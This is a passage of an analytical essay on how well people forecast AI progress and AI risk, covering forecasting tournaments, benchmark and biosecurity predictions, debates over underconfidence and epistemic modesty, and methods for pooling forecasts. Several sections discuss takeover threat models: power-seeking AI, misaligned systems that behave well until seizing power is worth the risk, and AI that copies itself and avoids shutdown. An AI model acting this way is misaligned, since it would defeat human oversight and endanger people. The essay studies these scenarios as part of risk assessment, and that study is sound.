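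The two remaining explanations are overconfidence, meaning the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, and directional error, meaning the ranges were centred too low. The forecasts were too low on all four AI questions, which fits directional error. Across the AI and climate questions together, however, the forecasters missed in both directions, as people do when their ranges are too narrow. Both errors probably contributed.

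Four results are little evidence for either. We can treat each figure in the table as the probability of at least as much progress as occurred, which should average about 50% over many questions if forecasters are well calibrated. If the four results were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about one time in a thousand, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about one time in 25. But the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the results were effectively a single event, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances are somewhere between these extremes, and the experts' record in particular could be bad luck.

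Other contests make it less likely that the superforecasters were just unlucky. From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores, including scores on MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind did so by the widest margin. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. This evidence partly overlaps with the tournament's, because both included MATH, but chance is a less likely explanation for an error that persisted after a year of feedback.

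The error could reasonably be called underconfidence. A forecaster might start with a 5% prior for some AI milestone because sudden advances are rare, then see a steep trend that justifies 60%, but distrust it and say 10%. Relative to the prior, this forecast is underconfident because it moves in the right direction but not nearly far enough. The tournament results support this account, since people who could have followed the trend used their own judgment and did worse than trend extrapolation.

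The trend's success covers all 38 questions, and the institute explains that simple algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. That success does not establish that a trend line drawn in 2022 would have predicted Olympiad gold. The imaginary forecaster's 10% was still overconfident, because it meant being 90% sure that the milestone would not arrive when the evidence made it more likely than not. Reluctance to trust the trend may explain how the forecaster reached that number.

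### Forecasts one year ahead

People who already expected fast progress predicted AI benchmark results more accurately, at least over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Half the participants expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

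| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
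| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts look excellent, but many participants made them after a helpful announcement. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. Figures from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that two-thirds of the participants on the leaderboard made their forecasts after this announcement. By then, more than half of the eventual rise in the best FrontierMath score had already happened.

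The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that some participants had left. Many had just said that the test looked hard, without extrapolating the existing trend. This is direct evidence of the reluctance, described above, to follow trends, though it comes from only a few dozen people.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. The participants were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities, but they underestimated how much people would pay for them and overestimated how much the public would worry.

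Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The median forecasts of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without human help), and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. On weapons, many participants had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat. They may have been right, but OpenAI's rules also allowed the weapons rating to rise if a model could help people with only basic training create a known kind of weapon, and participants underestimated that possibility.

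These three forecasts can be used to test whether the error was underconfidence or directional, because they fall on both sides of 50%. Squaring the odds improves two of them, raising 60% to 69% and 65% to 78%, but worsens the third by lowering it from 30% to 16%. The average Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29. Raising all three forecasts would have improved the score. Three ratings by one company are weak evidence, but they fit directional error better than underconfidence.

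Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the next year than those who expected them later. As in the tournament, forecasters' views about the distant future had little relation to their skill at short-term prediction.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of experts in 2025, partly to give policymakers a better guide than the claims of AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Most expected much slower progress than the heads of those companies did.

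Several of the experts' forecasts already look far too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the three original levels of FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. In 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on a fourth, harder level.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic in absolute terms because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

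The panel's other forecast for this year was of the longest 80% time horizon of any AI agent, a measure developed by METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time. In April 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

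Models have since improved a great deal. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. It does not give the success rate. If the rate is 50%, the 80% horizon will be much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on LessWrong, gives the older model GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven hours, roughly twice what the panel predicted. This estimate is rough because the tasks have changed, but the panel's median was almost certainly too low.

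From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Extending that rate from 1.5 hours in April gives about 3.4 hours at the end of December, which matches the expert panel's median forecast. More recent data suggested a doubling every four months, which gives 6.4 hours. The experts may have followed the long-run trend and put too little weight on signs that progress had sped up.

Cotra had the same problem despite trying to allow for it. In January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12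 hours, and that she expected more than 100 by December. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Even so, her January forecast seems to have been too low, and this is hard to attribute to timidity because she knew the data and deliberately forecast above the trend.

### Forecasts of biological risk

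Errors about what AI can do may also distort estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030.

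OpenAI's o3 had outscored expert virologists on the test by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the test, reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. When the institute published its study, a model on the market already had an ability that the participants had forecast for the next decade.

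The same experts had estimated how much this ability would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. By the experts' own estimates, their error about AI progress could have led them to underestimate the risk by a factor of five. An expert could have judged the consequences of the ability correctly, without hedging, and still have reported too low a risk because they thought the ability was years away.

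Whether the true risk was closer to 1.5% depends on how much an AI model that scores well on tests helps someone in a laboratory, and forecasters have overestimated that help. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned some of them to use AI models, in some cases with the biological safeguards removed, and the rest to use only the internet. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, which they reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

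The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three main tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, or about four people and five. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but about twenty of the novices with AI would have succeeded if the 27% prediction had been right. Superforecasters predicted 16% for the novices with AI, while virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest off at 40%.

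After seeing the results, participants lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. But the trial weakens the case for multiplying the risk by five as soon as a model passes a written test. Models passed the test sooner than the experts expected, but the experts may have overestimated how much passing it would raise the risk.

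### Forecasts that were too fast or too sure

Some forecasts of AI abilities have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known work, is a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development with dangerous results. In August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread noted that the scenario had SWE-bench scores reaching 85% by the end of that month, when the best score was about 75%. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. One version of the scenario's forecast also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the longest was 1.5 hours in April 2026.

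The project's staff made similar errors in the AI Digest survey. The AI Futures Project reports that one did worst on SWE-bench and two others on RE-Bench, in each case by predicting too much progress. All three still finished in the top tenth of the leaderboard. Cotra, who finished third, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had also been too optimistic about most of the 2025 benchmarks. In 2026, she erred by predicting too little progress.

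Confidence makes forecasting errors worse. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes Elon Musk's forecast that a digital superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive in 2025 and, failing that, would come "next year for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, the evidence is against him. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models had designed for them was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

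Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress in earlier years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasters may have tended to underestimate progress only since 2021, when it sped up, and a correction based on those years could fail if progress slowed.

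Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, invited the public to make forecasts because he thought people were too sure of their opinions. He wrote that many who now speak confidently about AI's future would have been just as confident five years earlier. Wide ranges can protect against overconfidence. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI experts gave 90% intervals for the dates of various milestones, and by 2023 only one interval had failed, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. That interval was for the video game Angry Birds, where the experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat humans by then. So few failures might mean that the intervals were too wide, but an interval that runs to 2040 can't be shown to have ended too early until 2040.

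Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 test more directly for underconfidence. She listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If she hedged too much, AI should manage nearly all of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, whereas if she underestimated AI progress, it should manage more of both than she predicted.

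She reviewed the list in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably create a simple story game. She thought it had also done one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, in spirit though perhaps not to the letter. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, which suggests that her forecasts tended to be too slow. Two of the easier tasks remained, organising a child's birthday party and making a coherent four-minute video. If AI does both by the end of December, all five easier tasks will have been done, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of five independent events an 80% chance will see all five happen about one time in three.

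## Whether doubt and disagreement are reasons to hedge

Some people hedge because they have read that experts are often overconfident, or because intelligent people disagree with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to popularise concern about AI risk, has argued against both reasons for years. He also thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and his critics accuse him of being far too sure.

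### Overcorrecting for bias

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Sin of Underconfidence*, warned that people who study bias may correct for it too much. Someone who has read a hundred experiments on overconfidence knows they are probably biased, but not by how much. They lower their confidence a little, worry this was not enough, and lower it again. Social pressure also encourages underconfidence, because people see overconfidence as arrogant and excessive modesty as charming.

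He calls underconfidence a "stopping mistake" because it prevents people from gaining the experience that would correct it. A person who overrates their ability will try something hard, fail and learn from it, while a person who underrates it may never try. His remedy is to test the ability. He once suspected that he could win the AI-Box experiment, a role-play in which one player pretends to be a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. He tried it, then later played for large sums of money and won only one game in three. After that he knew roughly where his limit was and did not have to argue himself into more or less confidence.

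Yudkowsky offers no data on how common overcorrection is, and the experiments on warnings and training show little of it. The officials Friedman studied were still overconfident after reading about other officials' overconfidence, and the trained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were not underconfident. But unlike Yudkowsky's readers, neither group had spent years reading about bias.

His point about missing experience applies better to abilities than to forecasts. A singer who never auditions doesn't find out how she would have done, but a forecaster who says 60% instead of 90% still finds out whether the event happened. The hedging eventually shows in the forecaster's record, as it did for the Canadian analysts. It stays hidden only if the forecaster gives no numbers or forecasts only distant events, as many assessors of AI risk do.

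Yudkowsky later described a related problem, "anxious underconfidence", which is a fear of failure out of proportion to its consequences. One of his examples is a would-be entrepreneur who had programmed in every previous job but wanted to study for months before facing a demanding job interview. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview first. He thinks the telltale sign is that people leave their pessimism about themselves untested even when a test would be easy and failure harmless. An AI evaluator might show the same sign if they doubted they could recognise a dangerous model but never tried to identify one that a colleague had secretly trained to misbehave and placed among other models.

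Yudkowsky estimated that about 90% of the advice he gave in person about confidence was to be more confident. People who ask him for advice are not a random sample, so his estimate is weak evidence about forecasters or evaluators in general.

### The argument for epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty is the view that one should move one's beliefs a long way toward those of equally well-placed people who disagree. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

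1. People who are as capable and well informed as I am disagree with me.
2. I have no reason, apart from my opinion on the disputed question itself, to think that I am more likely to be right than they are.
3. Therefore, I should move a long way toward their view.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to support the conclusion. He proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they started with the same priors and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note doubts about the theorem's relevance to real disputes. People often start with different priors, and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge.

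Yudkowsky objects to modesty as a general rule. He accepts that an amateur should defer to the market about the short-term price of a heavily traded share, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. Few other institutions work this way. Someone who knows better than a hospital's doctors cannot earn millions by saving more patients, so the doctors' mistake may persist. Estimates of the risk of human extinction are even less protected against error, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

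Yudkowsky also suspects that modesty appeals to people because it protects their status. For example, someone who drops the third ball while learning to juggle may prefer to believe that nobody can juggle three. But he also says that critics should show an idea to be wrong before they speculate about why people believe it, and his suspicion is no evidence that modesty is wrong.

The first premise is often doubtful for AI risk. Employees of AI companies can study models that outsiders have never seen, while many superforecasters have no technical background. Some disputes are also about definitions rather than probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates disagreements about definitions and morals from those about facts and causes. A disagreement about definitions is no reason to change an estimate. In the 2022 tournament, for example,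 the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore appear to differ by a factor of four if one was estimating the chance of catastrophe and the other the chance of extinction.

The second premise is more plausible when we compare groups, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions. But each side can find independent reasons to discount the other. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, points out that the people who have thought most about AI risk may tend to overestimate it, since someone who finds the danger implausible is unlikely to spend years studying it. The worried side can reply that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. Neither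 reason is strong enough to settle the dispute, but someone who wants to reject the second premise can usually find a reason to do so.

Even if both premises hold, modesty can make a person either more or less certain, depending on what others believe, so the premises do not imply that one should move toward 50%. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and whose equally well-informed colleagues all say 2%, should lower their estimate and so become more certain that there will be no catastrophe. If their estimate were 70% and their colleagues all said 95%, they should become more certain that there will be one.

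The number of people who hold a view also matters less if they got it from one another. Garfinkel worries about "deference cascades", in which newcomers adopt the opinion of someone who adopted it from a prominent thinker. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised Garfinkel's post, raised the related problem that some people report what their own reasoning suggests, while others report what they believe after allowing for everyone else's opinions. If we reward the second group for sounding reasonable, the same few opinions will circulate and people who think independently will look reckless. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating both the estimate their own reasoning suggests and the one they reach after allowing for other people's opinions.

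### Why 50% is not a neutral answer

Giving every possible outcome an equal chance does not produce a unique probability, because the result depends on how we divide the outcomes. This is a problem for people who treat 50% as the humble answer when they know very little about a question because they think it expresses maximum uncertainty.

| Outcomes, each given an equal chance | Chance of catastrophe |
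|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% |
| AI never becomes powerful enough to be dangerous; powerful AI does what people want; powerful AI is misaligned but people contain it; catastrophe | 25% |
| Catastrophe in the 2030s; in the 2040s; and so on for each decade to the 2090s; no catastrophe this century | 87.5% |

Answering 50% to every question also leads to contradictions. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will be the main cause of human extinction this century, and the same chance to nuclear war and to a pandemic. Only one can be the main cause, yet the probabilities add up to 150%. Someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100 implies that there is no chance of a first catastrophe between those dates.

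A person who moves an estimate toward 50% is therefore making a claim about AI, and needs evidence for it.

### Multiplying hedged steps

Hedging can also lower an estimate of the probability of catastrophe without the assessor noticing. This may happen when the assessor splits the catastrophe into several necessary steps, estimates the probability of each one given the steps before it, and multiplies. Suppose there are six steps and the evidence supports 80% for each. The probability of catastrophe is 0.8⁶, or 26%. An assessor who hedges by giving each step 60% gets 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Underconfidence about each step has made them overconfident about safety, since they are 95% sure of it when the evidence supports only 74%.

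*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave rough probabilities for six premises about what will happen by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
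|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
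| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares thinks that even 10% would be much too low. Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that this was still a little low.

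Part of the objection is to the method. Yudkowsky argues that people are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95%, and that they forget how much the earlier steps, if true, should change their estimates of the later ones. He calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". If the first four of Carlsmith's premises came true, for instance, the world would already contain AI systems doing enormous damage, and the fifth might look much more likely than it does today.

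Soares also objects that many routes lead to disaster, and a list of necessary steps will miss some of them. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody found it attractive to use. In reply, Carlsmith suggested another route, in which researchers build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts in his report that routes outside the six premises would add to the total probability.

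On this view, listing what must go right is more natural. Suppose humanity survives only if six safeguards all hold, and the evidence supports 95% for each. The chance of survival is 0.95⁶, or 74%, so the risk is the same 26% as before. An assessor who hedges by giving each safeguard 80% will put the chance of survival at 26% and the risk at 74%. Hedging can therefore turn a true risk of 26% into an estimate of 4.7% or 74%, depending on whether the assessor lists steps to disaster or conditions for survival. Anyone who did the calculation both ways would notice the error, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival would add up to only 31%.

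But hedging of this kind does not explain Carlsmith's low figure. Two of the six premises have probabilities below 50%, which hedging would have raised. If we correct all six for underconfidence by squaring their odds, the four higher probabilities rise, the two at 40% fall to 31%, and the product only rises from 5.1% to 5.3%. To get a much higher product, a critic has to argue that the 40% figures are too low. Raising both to 60% would give about 12%.

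The dispute over the fifth premise, about humanity losing power, shows what such an argument involves. Carlsmith lists many things that a power-seeking AI might need, including computing power, money, secrecy and human help, and notes that developing new technology can require laboratories and slow physical experiments. People might contain a series of worsening failures, each of which could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. But Carlsmith also writes that these corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from failures, if careful companies lose out to careless ones, or if a misaligned system behaves well until seizing power is worth the risk.

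Soares expects much less resistance. He thinks the main obstacle to overwhelming power is the quality of the AI's thinking. In his view, a sufficiently capable system could design microscopic machines that spread silently and kill everyone at once, and it could use the internet to hire people for the physical work. If he is right, most of the obstacles on Carlsmith's list hardly matter. Much of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from this disagreement about technology, and better arithmetic would not resolve it.

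The best defence of splitting the argument into steps is that it made that disagreement easier to find. It also lets researchers gather evidence on one claim at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) did this with claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. Splitting the argument also limits how much probability people can consistently give a story of disaster they find convincing, since a story cannot be more probable than its least probable step. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise, for example, cannot consistently put the probability of this kind of catastrophe above 40%. The number of steps may matter less than critics fear, because Carlsmith's version with three premises also came to about 5%. This is weak evidence, though, because the same person chose the probabilities for both versions.

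### The record of a confident pessimist

Yudkowsky's predictions show the danger of too little doubt. In a post, Garfinkel reviews several of them and argues that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who have long studied AI risk.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, his small team expected to build an AI that surpassed humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither prediction came true.

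In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that a small group with a few deep insights and little computing power could build an AI that would rewrite its own code and transform the world abruptly. Garfinkel calculates that this scenario involved economic output growing more than a trillionfold, and thinks Yudkowsky gave only weak reasons for it. AI has since advanced mainly through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had considered more important than Yudkowsky did.

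Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's confidence in arguments whose conclusions nobody can yet check. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%. His case relied heavily on the assumption that AI would improve very suddenly, which many researchers came to doubt.

This review is weaker evidence than a calibration study. Garfinkel chose the examples because they were bad, and says a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Most of them also lack numerical probabilities, so nobody can score them. Garfinkel later wrote that the post should have either defended its conclusion about deference more fully or only presented the examples as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

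Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident but, after correcting for this, would still give his general outlook a good deal of weight. Ngo argues that other people have cleaner records mainly because they made no bold claims when the field was new, and that many of those who study AI risk have since moved toward Yudkowsky's views. Ngo also thinks that, when deciding which ideas to take seriously, it matters little whether someone is 90% or 45% sure.

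Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the exact number can matter a great deal when people divide money between causes. If AI is 99.99% certain to destroy humanity, then preventing a pandemic that would do the same makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000. At 50%, it does so in half of all cases. The participants were not sure that Yudkowsky believed 99.99%, and Ngo guessed that his figure was about 95%. Even at 95%, work on such pandemics would be worth only a tenth as much as at 50%.

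Garfinkel put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. The review of Yudkowsky's record does not by itself support a number that low. If a witness turns out to be unreliable, we should give their testimony less weight, but that doesn't make the opposite of what they said more likely.

### Eight weeks of argument

If modesty is right, well-informed people who argue at length should come closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

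Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged deeply enough with the arguments about AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute organised a smaller project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the project recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

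The sceptics first read material arguing that AI is dangerous. Over eight weeks, the two groups debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for concerned participants. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement.

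| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
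| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics had little influence on even the small change in the concerned group's median. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of the growing political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to take notice.

The definition of existential catastrophe was very strict, requiring either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The strictness explains part of the gap between the groups, but not most of it, since their estimates of the chance that AI would kill most of humanity also differed by a factor of 32.

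Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. They tested 33 of the most promising with quick forecasts and studied four in more depth. For example, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% might have as a crux some encouraging event they think is 20% likely. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. The average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must be 25%, since otherwise the participant should change their estimate now.

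One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, and a no would reassure the concerned group. The organisers calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

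The two groups seem to have begun with different priors, so Aumann's theorem does not apply. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

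Many participants in both groups stressed that long-range forecasts are uncertain. One sceptic called them "very unreliable", but the sceptics' median forecast still implied 99.88% confidence that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For someone who starts by assuming that the world changes slowly, distrust of complicated predictions is a reason to keep their estimate of the risk near zero. Doubt about forecasting can therefore lead someone to be very confident, and whether they are overconfident depends on how well the evidence supports their starting assumption.

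Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering reason for the lack of movement in the earlier tournament, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they expect no embarrassing feedback about their accuracy. Similar stubbornness appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported some change in beliefs and 24% reported none, while most of the others said it was complicated. Those scholars often had results from joint studies to consider, whereas the AI forecasters must wait until 2030 for most of their results.

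The participants did give weight to other people's opinions, but mainly to those of people they already agreed with. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. That is a sensible reason to update, but if everyone waits for their peers to update first, a group may keep an estimate that its members would have abandoned on their own.

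## How extremizing corrects cautious forecasts

An organisation that consults several forecasters usually wants a single probability, called a pooled forecast. The obvious way to get one is to average their answers. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, but the average tends to be underconfident even if none of the forecasters is. Extremizing corrects this by moving the pooled forecast further from 50%, or from a chosen prior.

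### Why an average is too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace the problem partly to the ends of the probability scale, where forecasts have more room to err toward the middle than toward the end. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster gets this right, a second gives odds three times too low (3 to 1, or 75%), and a third gives odds three times too high (27 to 1, or 96%). Both mistaken forecasts are off by a factor of three in odds, but the low one is 15 percentage points under and the high one only 6 over, so the three probabilities average 87%.

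The median is still 90%, and so is the average of the log odds once we convert it back to a probability. So anyone who pools forecasts can avoid most of this distortion by choosing a different kind of average.

The other reason applies to every kind of average. Each forecaster has only part of the available information, and a sensible person who has seen little evidence stays close to the prior. The group as a whole knows more than any member, but an average of their answers can't reflect this.

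Suppose two people start from a 50% prior, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Each person's evidence has moved the odds from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, multiplying them by 7/3. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply by 7/3 twice and get odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, whereas averaging the two forecasts gives 70%.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which neither forecaster is underconfident. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads, and one who sees tails should give zero. If two forecasters each see a separate flip of that coin, there are three possible results.

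| Flips | Forecasts | Average | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 67% and 67% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 67% and 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Both tails | 0% and 0% | 0% | 0% |

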